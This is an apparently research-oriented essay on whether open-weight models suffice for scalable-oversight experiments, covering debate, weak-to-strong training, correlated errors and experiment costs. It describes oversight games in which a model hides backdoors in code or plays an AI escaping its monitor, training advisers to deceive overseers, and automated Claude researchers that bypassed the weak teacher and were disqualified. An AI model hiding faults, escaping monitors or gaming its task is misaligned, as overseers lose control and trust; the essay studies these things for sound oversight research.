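| Writing olympiad proofs (points out of 42) | Kimi K3: 35 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 42 | Median contestant: 16 |
| Grading olympiad proofs (kappa with experts) | DeepSeek V4 Flash: 0.63 | GPT-5: 0.56 | Two experts with each other: 0.76 |
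| Reviewing papers (automatic benchmark) | DeepSeek V4 Pro: 48.5% | Claude Opus 4.7: 50.5% | – |
| Diagnosis in simulated consultations | Kimi K3: 78.7% | Claude Opus 5: 74.0% | Physicians: 57.0% |
| Dermatology questions | Llama 4 Scout, with cited sources: 87.5% | – | Physicians: 70.8% |

The scores for writing proofs come from Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents* (2026), a blog post by the maker of a coding tool. Three other open-weight models scored 30, one point above the cutoff for a gold medal. The cheapest of them, DeepSeek V4 Flash, cost 12 cents for its best run, compared with about $17 for Claude Fable 5. But Cline kept each model's best of several attempts at each problem, and other models graded the proofs. When Moshkov's team had models grade the proofs from Nvidia's open-weight system, those models gave about two points more than the official graders. An error of that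 size would put all three models below the cutoff.

Nvidia's system is better evidence that open-weight models can win gold, because official graders awarded its 30 points. DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model from 2025, also did well with human graders, scoring 61.9% on the harder of the two problem sets by Luong's team, behind only Google's Gemini Deep Think at 65.7%, according to The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*.

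Ospanov and colleagues found that training models on machine-generated flawed proofs brought their grades closer to the experts', so researchers may be able to further improve an open-weight grader such as DeepSeek V4 Flash in the same way.

The paper-review scores are less informative. Kim and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro scored two points below Claude Opus 4.7 and seven above GPT-5.4, but their automatic rater was much more lenient than the scientists. In medicine, Kimi K3 led Opus 5 by seven cases out of 150, so the two are roughly level.

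The evidence on code review is less direct. Yang and colleagues compared models' performance with their cost and found that OpenAI's smaller models were mostly the best at low cost and Anthropic's larger models at high cost. The nearest evidence for open-weight models comes from cybersecurity. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, and Opus 4.6 found 48% of the bugs in CRBugBench. If the two models were also equally good at reviewing code, GLM-5.2 would find about half of those bugs, but looking for security flaws is only part of code review.

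According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each when given security fixes that had been published but had not yet reached users. The model could evidently identify a flaw from the change that fixed it. A reviewer has the harder job of finding the flaw before a fix exists.

Law is the hardest domain to judge, because there are no recent scores comparing even closed models with practising lawyers. GPT-4 was good enough for tests with lay overseers in 2023, and current open-weight models are much stronger than it in general. A team could cheaply check whether an open-weight model is good enough by running it on the team's legal questions before recruiting anyone.

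### What researchers can do with the weights

Having the weights is useful mainly because researchers can train the model on an overseer's judgements and check whether its answers become more correct as the overseer approves more of them. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, but the company decides which methods and data to allow.

Wen's team trained open-weight models in this way, and the open weights also made the work easier for others to check. Chandna and colleagues could rerun the reading experiment, replace the model and restore the missing text. With a closed model that only its developer could train, they could have criticised the design but not shown the effect of changing it.

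With open weights, researchers can also train an adviser to be better at deceiving its overseer. Many debate experiments ask a closed model to argue for a wrong answer, but the model may refuse or argue weakly, and it hasn't been trained to fool that particular overseer. Researchers can reward an open-weight model each time the overseer accepts a wrong answer. The model should then learn which mistakes the overseer tends to miss, as a model trained on flawed ratings might do by accident. Catching this adviser's errors is a much harder test of an oversight method than catching honest mistakes.

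Researchers can also read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. A typical experiment would

1. record the activations while the model gives answers already known to be right or wrong
2. train a simple classifier to tell the two apart
3. test the classifier on new questions
4. show its warnings to some overseers but not to others.

Wen's team needed this kind of access to test their detector, because a paid interface normally returns only text.

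A saved copy of the weights lets researchers repeat an experiment years later with the same model. Repeating the main experiment by Recchia's team exactly requires the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and OpenAI decides how long to offer it. Open weights don't guarantee identical results, though. Cline warns that problems at the companies hosting open-weight models can shift scores slightly, so researchers should also record the software and settings they used. They should also read the licence, because Epoch AI classes some open-weight models as restricted in use.

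All of this is harder with the largest models. The download page for Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3.1-Pro lists 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than any single graphics processor can hold, and training needs several times as much memory as running the model. A university team might rent access to Kimi from a hosting company, but it would probably train a smaller model, such as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, or the 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.6, which scored 16 points on Cline's olympiad test, the same as the median contestant.

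For experiments that change or inspect the model, the relevant lag is between the frontier and the largest open-weight model a team can afford to train. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year. A model a year behind the frontier still far outperforms a lay overseer on many tasks.

### What open-weight models lack

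Published estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones include only closed models with public scores. Companies sometimes keep their most capable models to themselves for safety or commercial reasons, as Epoch AI points out, so the true lag is probably longer. If an unreleased model has learned a new way of misleading its overseers, outside researchers can't study that behavior until an open-weight model learns it too.

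Developers may also remove abilities before they publish the weights. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Maier (2026) reports that Moonshot AI measured how well the model could write working exploits (programs that attack security flaws) and deliberately reduced that ability. This was a reasonable precaution, but it complicates research on code review. If Kimi misses a security bug that a closed model finds, the cause may be this reduction rather than a general lack of skill. People outside the company can't easily tell how much the change affected related abilities, such as finding security flaws.

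Published weights reveal little about how the developer trained the model. According to Maier, Moonshot AI trained K3.1 Pro by reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task at once. Outsiders who download the model don't get the tasks, the reward rules or the raters' judgements. They can train it further against a weak overseer of their own and see whether it learns to mislead, but that won't establish whether Moonshot AI's training taught it to mislead, or whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's training would teach a model to do so. Only the developers can test the set-up they actually use, for instance by repeating part of the training with better ratings and comparing the results.

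### A budget for one experiment

A rough budget for the main experiment by Recchia's team shows how little of the cost lies in the model. With 106 people each researching 48 questions for 20 minutes, the total is

106 × 48 × 20 minutes = 101,760 minutes,

or about 1,700 hours. That is close to a year of full-time work for one person, and it leaves out the time participants spent reading answers and recording their estimates. At $17.50 per question, the basic pay comes to about $89,000. The accuracy bonuses for the 39 people in the second wave would add roughly $21,000 if they answered 74% of questions correctly.

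All participants read the same answers, so the model only had to produce 48. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists that model at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. If each question takes 1,000 input tokens and the model writes 20,000 tokens, including its reasoning, one answer costs about 20 cents and all 48 cost less than $10. Writing a new answer for every participant and every question would cost about $1,000, just over 1% of the basic pay. Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as Kimi, according to Willison, but the total would still be trivial, so price is no reason to prefer an open-weight model for an experiment of this kind.

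The next constraint is paying experts for reliable answers. GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions. A model that was right 95% of the time would make 12 errors in about 240 questions, and having every participant research all of them would take 8,480 hours. The researchers could instead run the model on 240 questions for about $50, then show participants the 12 it got wrong and 36 it got right. But to identify the errors, they would need reliable answers to all 240 questions. At about $270 per question, roughly what GPQA spent, those answers would cost some $64,000.

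Human raters are also the tighter limit in training experiments that rely on them. Ten thousand ratings at 20 minutes each would take 3,300 hours and cost $175,000 at the same rate of pay. This helps explain why Wen's team used automatic stand-ins for human raters during training and paid people only to judge the results.

Access to models is a tighter limit than the cost of human judgements when an experiment needs an unreleased model, a company's own training set-up or the hardware to train a model as large as Kimi. The same can be true when a weaker model acts as the overseer, as in the experiments by Elasky's team, because nobody has to pay for thousands of human judgements. A team with little money could use a weaker model to compare many oversight methods, then hire people to test only the most promising ones.

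## Does the research need the strongest models, or only a gap

Small models are enough for an oversight experiment if the results also hold for larger ones. Whether they do depends on which of two premises is right.

The gap premise is that a method's success depends on how far the model is ahead of its overseer, not on how capable either is. If so, a small model could stand in for a human overseer, and a medium-sized model for a system that outperforms every expert. The capability premise is that success also depends on how capable they are. Stronger models may make new kinds of error, give overseers better help and argue more persuasively for wrong answers, so a method could work on weak models and fail on strong ones, or the reverse.

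Researchers seldom defend the gap premise outright, but many experiments rely on it. Cotra relied on a cautious version, expecting that techniques that had worked at several levels of ability would have a good chance of working at a level slightly above that of the best experts. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a training experiment in which "the weak model stands in for humans" and a stronger model stands in for the systems people might someday need to oversee.

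### Anthropic's reasons for working at the frontier

Anthropic has also defended the capability premise. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need for safety research on frontier models as a major reason for the company's existence. It argues that large models differ in kind from small ones, sometimes because of sudden changes, and adds four more specific reasons:

- Many of the most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human level.
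- Some safety methods, including debate, can work only on large models.
- Researchers need to know how methods and models' safety properties change as models grow.
- If future models turn out to be very dangerous, compelling evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

The claim about debate no longer requires a frontier model. Open-weight models are now much more capable than the 2023 version of GPT-4, so a method that needed a large model by that year's standards can run on one that anyone can download. The need to track changes with scale is a reason to test models of many sizes, including the largest. The other two reasons for using the strongest models are harder to dismiss, because a problem that first appears in the most capable models can't be studied in weaker ones.

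Anthropic acknowledged that frontier safety research could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology. *The Checklist*, a plan written from the company's point of view, says that its safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. According to *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, critics call this reasoning an excuse to build more capable AI for profit and status. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the premise that safety work depends on frontier models, but it can be tested whatever the company's motives are.

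### Rating overseers like chess players

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes with the capability of both sides. They had 14 language models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat oversight:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one player who is secretly eliminating them. The villagers are the overseers.
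- In Debate, the judge is the overseer, and the debaters argue for three rounds.
- In Backdoor Code, a model hides a fault in a program. The program must still pass its usual tests but fail on an input that the model has chosen. The overseer has to notice that something is wrong.
- In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays its monitor. A third model narrates the story and decides after five turns whether the AI got out.

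Every model played both roles against the others, and the researchers gave it two Elo ratings per game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Elo ratings come from chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. If the overseer's rating is *O* and the opponent's is *M*, the overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*M* − *O*)/400</sup>).

An overseer rated 100 points below its opponent wins 1 / (1 + 10<sup>0.25</sup>) = 36% of the time. The chance falls to 24% at 200 points below and 9% at 400.

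The researchers measured general ability with a separate Elo score from Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by people's preferences between their answers. They fitted lines relating this score to the ratings in each game, then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent were 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
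| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Success generally fell as the gap widened. Debate's success rate stayed the highest, at 51.7%, but largely because its judge chooses between two answers and would be right half the time by guessing. In the other games, a player acting at random almost never wins. Debate's result is therefore only weak evidence that it can work across a gap this wide.

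The estimates also go beyond the data. The models' general scores ranged from 1103 to 1377, so the largest possible gap was 274 points, and no overseer faced an opponent 400 points ahead. The models date from early 2025 or before, and they tried to defeat oversight only because they were instructed to.

### When both sides improve

Elo ratings are specific to a game, and an overseer's rating may rise faster or more slowly with general ability than its opponent's. So although the Elo formula uses only the difference between the two ratings, it doesn't assume that only the gap in general ability matters.

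Suppose that each extra point of general ability adds *a* points to a model's rating as overseer and *b* points to its rating as opponent. If both sides gain *x* points of general ability, the opponent's lead in the game changes by

(*b* − *a*) × *x*.

When *a* and *b* are equal, the lead stays the same and the gap premise holds. When *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.5, an overseer that starts 100 points behind draws level after both sides gain 200 points of general ability. Its chance of winning rises from 36% to 50%, even though the gap in general ability hasn't changed.

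In the fitted lines, *a* was larger than *b* in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, so oversight in these games should get easier as both sides improve, if the gap between them stays fixed. In Debate, the judges improved with general ability while the debaters' ratings hardly moved, except on one of the four question sets, where neither side improved much.

In Backdoor Code, by contrast, stronger models succeeded more often because they more often produced a program that met the technical requirements. Among the programs that did, those written by stronger models were no more likely to escape notice. The weaker models mostly failed at the programming, so the result is better evidence that the task requires a minimum level of skill than that stronger models are better at deception.

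Engels and colleagues expected that a model below some minimum level of general ability would gain nothing in a game from small improvements. Above that minimum, they expected its rating to rise steadily, then level off once the model played as well as the game allows. They saw this pattern in a simple counting game with a known best strategy. Experiments on models below the minimum would be misleading whatever the size of the gap, and a line fitted to the steady rise can't be used to predict where the rating will level off.

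The researchers also studied chains of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Oversight has to succeed at every step, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. The estimates in the table assume the best number of steps for each game.

Suppose that a model's ratings as an overseer and as an opponent both rise point for point with its general ability, and that its overseer rating is always 300 points higher. If the opponent's general ability is 400 points above the overseer's, a single step leaves the overseer 100 points behind, with a 36% chance of success. With two steps of 200 points each, the overseer is 100 points ahead in both, and the chance that both succeed is 64% × 64% = 41%. Without the 300-point advantage, a single step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps 6%.

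A chain like this depends on the answer to the larger question, because each link has about the same gap as the one before but at a higher level of capability. If oversight at a fixed gap gets harder as both sides improve, the later links are the most likely to fail.

### Debates before a weaker judge

Early debate experiments mostly used an induced gap, in which the judge could not read the text under discussion. One of these, *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan et al., 2024), contradicts the fear that better arguers will fool more judges, though quotations from the hidden text probably account for some of the benefit. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the work to mathematics, programming and logic, where no text was hidden from the judge, and found that debate had a smaller advantage over one-sided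 advice.

Elasky and colleagues also let the judge see everything. One copy of the stronger model solved a problem and argued for its solution, and another copy criticised or endorsed it. The judge then decided whether the solution was correct. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic.

The table shows what share of problems each model could solve by itself and how many points debate added to the judge's score. The score averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

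| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the prompt |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4, not significant |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
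| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

In the three pairs that gained from debate, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge did not reject many more correct solutions.

The three programming pairs come closest to testing the two premises. The stronger model led by just under nine points in both the gpt-oss pair and the larger Qwen pair, but only the Qwen judge benefited from debate. Qwen3-4B did not benefit from having Qwen3.5-35B as a critic, although Qwen3.5-35B outperformed it by 13 points. When Qwen3.5-35B was the judge, it did benefit from having Qwen3.5-122B as a critic, which outperformed it by less than nine points. Debate therefore helped in the more capable Qwen pair and not in the less capable one, even though the more capable pair had the smaller performance gap.

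That favours the capability premise, but a defender of the gap premise can reasonably reply that the gap in evaluation ability may matter more than the gap in performance. Qwen3.5-35B was less than one point better than Qwen3-4B at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, while Qwen3.5-122B was clearly better than Qwen3.5-35B. So the evaluation gap widened as the performance gap narrowed. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the evaluation gap from that of general capability, since the three pairs that gained were also the most capable.

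The judges also differed in how often they did their own checks. In a sample of correct verdicts, the judges that gained from debate had checked for themselves in 91% to 100% of the full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of cases under consultancy but only 31% with a critic present. Its failure to check may reflect how OpenAI trained it more than the size of the capability gap, so widening the gap might not fix the problem.

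Elasky and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, in which larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise. So even if the capability premise is right, we can't infer from it whether oversight will get easier or harder.

### Weak teachers and strong students

An overseer can also supervise a model by labelling its training examples. Burns and colleagues found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends their work. The usual explanation for the finding is that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge, and even flawed labels can bring it out.

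Researchers measure success by the share of the possible improvement that the student achieves:

(trained student − teacher) / (student trained on ground truth − teacher).

A score of 0 means that the student matched its teacher, and 1 means that it did as well as a student trained on correct labels. Goel's team used models of one to nine billion parameters. Their teachers averaged 79.2%, students trained on the teachers' labels 82.5%, and students trained on ground truth 86.3%, which gives a score of 3.3 / 7.1, or about 0.46.

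Anthropic set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to raise this score. The student was Qwen3-4B-Base, an open-weight model with four billion parameters, and the teacher was a Qwen1.5 chat model with half a billion. Two researchers had spent seven days refining four known methods and reached 0.23. The Claude copies reached 0.97 after five more days. Their work totaled 800 hours and cost about $18,000.

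Some copies found ways to bypass the weak teacher. One had the student pick the most common answer to each maths question, because that answer was usually right. Another ran code against tests to check whether it was correct. Anthropic disqualified both, because a method that doesn't use the weak teacher provides no evidence about weak oversight.

The researchers developed the methods on chat tasks, then tried the best two on maths and programming. The best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on programming. The runner-up scored 0.75 on maths but made the student worse at programming. Anthropic then applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, and found no statistically significant improvement.

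This seems to be limited evidence against the gap premise. A method that closed almost the whole gap between two tiny models did not measurably improve a much larger one, but Anthropic tried only one method, scored it simply, and changed the training system along with the model. Anthropic attributes the result to the Claude copies' tendency to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given. If that is right, the method might also fail on a different pair of tiny models. Testing it on several such pairs would take little compute, and failure there would suggest that the original result was too specific to its models and data, regardless of model size.

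### Whether stronger models make the same mistakes

Two pairs of models can have the same gap but differ in how useful the weaker model is as an overseer, because an overseer can't correct mistakes it shares with the model it oversees. Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from training when their mistakes differed more from their teacher's. This relationship was weaker but still present after controlling for the difference in accuracy. The teachers also contributed some knowledge of their own, since their students correctly answered 42% of the questions that the teacher had got right and a student trained on ground truth had got wrong.

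If models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, a fixed gap becomes less useful at higher levels. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. They found more similar mistakes in the more accurate groups, even after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, including models from different companies. When two of the 71 models on one leaderboard both got a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When models judged answers without an answer key, they also underrated models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the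 right answer as an error.

Faulty answer keys could produce part of this trend, because they account for a larger share of models' apparent errors as the models improve. Two models that both give the right answer to a question with a wrong key will seem to share a mistake. The leaderboard used MMLU questions, some of which are faulty.

Forecasting questions are less exposed to this problem, because their answers can be checked against what happens. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This suggests that a model is an imperfect stand-in for a human overseer, because a human's mistakes may differ more from those of the model under review. It doesn't show that similarity grows with capability.

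The trend has continued with recent models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. Errors by GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open-weight models.

To see what that means for oversight, we need the models' error rates as well. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two models are wrong together. If their error rates are *p* and *q* and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the chance is

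*pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

The table applies this to the averages that Hossain and colleagues report. An error counts as exposed if the other model disagrees.

| | Error rate | Correlation | Both wrong | Errors exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open-weight models | 34% | 0.20 | 16% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 8% | 0.56 | 5% | 40% |

Compared with weaker models, the frontier models are much less often wrong on the same question, because they are seldom wrong. But when one of them does make a mistake, another is less likely to expose it.

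Choosing an overseer from another developer helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the judgements of 15 open-weight models about claims from the models' internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models in a pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another kind, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family. Shared errors also weaken majority votes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

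Errors were much less correlated in pairs with a wide gap. Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.07 between the errors of frontier models and those of small open-weight ones. At their average error rates of 11% and 34%, the small model would disagree with about 57% of the frontier model's errors. It would also disagree with a third of the frontier model's correct choices, so the small model would be wrong in more than four-fifths of their disagreements. Different mistakes are useful only if something else, such as a critique that the overseer can check, helps to settle which model is right.

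An experiment with a tiny overseer and a frontier model may therefore poorly represent a chain in which each overseer is only slightly weaker than the model it oversees, because the tiny overseer is less accurate but more independent.

### Holding the gap fixed

None of these studies varied capability while keeping the gap constant. An experiment that did so could separate the two premises:

1. Choose a task with reliable ground truth and a wide range of difficulty, such as programming problems with thorough tests.
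2. Pick four or five levels of capability. At each level, find several pairs of models in which the stronger one has the same lead over its overseer.
3. Have the overseer judge the stronger model's solutions alone, then with a critique from a second copy of that model. One critique should be enough, since Elasky and colleagues found that further rounds of argument added nothing.
4. Measure how much the critique improves the overseer's judgement, and whether the overseer does better than it would by always accepting the critic's verdict.
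5. Repeat the test with critics that the researchers have trained to mislead, because honest help and persuasive deception may not grow at the same rate.

If the gap premise is right, the benefit should be about the same at every level. A benefit that steadily grew or shrank would support the capability premise.

Deciding what counts as the same gap is the hard part. Elasky's results suggest matching the evaluation gap, measured before the overseer gets any help, and recording the performance gap alongside it. Whether two gaps match also depends on the scale. Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% multiplies the odds of being right by 1.5, but the same multiplication raises 90% to only 93%, so pairs matched in percentage points won't be matched in odds. The researchers should choose one scale before they see the results and report the other as a check.

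Problems that are hard for the weakest pair will be trivial for the strongest. Using harder problems at each level leaves enough errors for the overseer to catch, but then a change in benefit might come from the problems rather than the pairs. Each level could share half its problems with the next, so that researchers could compare neighbouring pairs on the same problems.

The experiment would need many pairs. With 1,000 problems per condition and accuracy around 75%, chance could shift the difference between two pairs' benefits by about five points. The benefits in Elasky's pairs varied far more than that, from none to almost 16 points, so with only one pair per level, an apparent trend could easily be due to the particular models chosen. Each level should include models from several developers, and the researchers should measure how much each overseer's mistakes overlap with its partner's.

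A smaller version with human overseers would test whether models are good stand-ins for them. Beginners could oversee an older model, working programmers a stronger one, and specialists one of the best available, with the same lead at each level. Recchia's freelancers and GPT-4 would have suited the lowest level of a similar experiment on law. If critiques helped human and model overseers by similar amounts at each level, researchers could rely more on the cheaper model overseers.

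If the benefit grows with capability, a method that fails on small models, as debate did with the gpt-oss pair, may still be worth trying on large ones. If the benefit shrinks, success on small models is a poor reason to trust a method on larger ones. If it stays level, researchers can do most of the research on small models.

Researchers could use open-weight models at every level except the highest, since these models trail the frontier by only months. Anthropic, OpenAI or Google could add a pair that includes an unreleased model and publish the benefit without releasing the model. Even a flat trend up to that point wouldn't rule out a sudden change in the next generation, which is the possibility Anthropic takes most seriously in its argument for frontier research.
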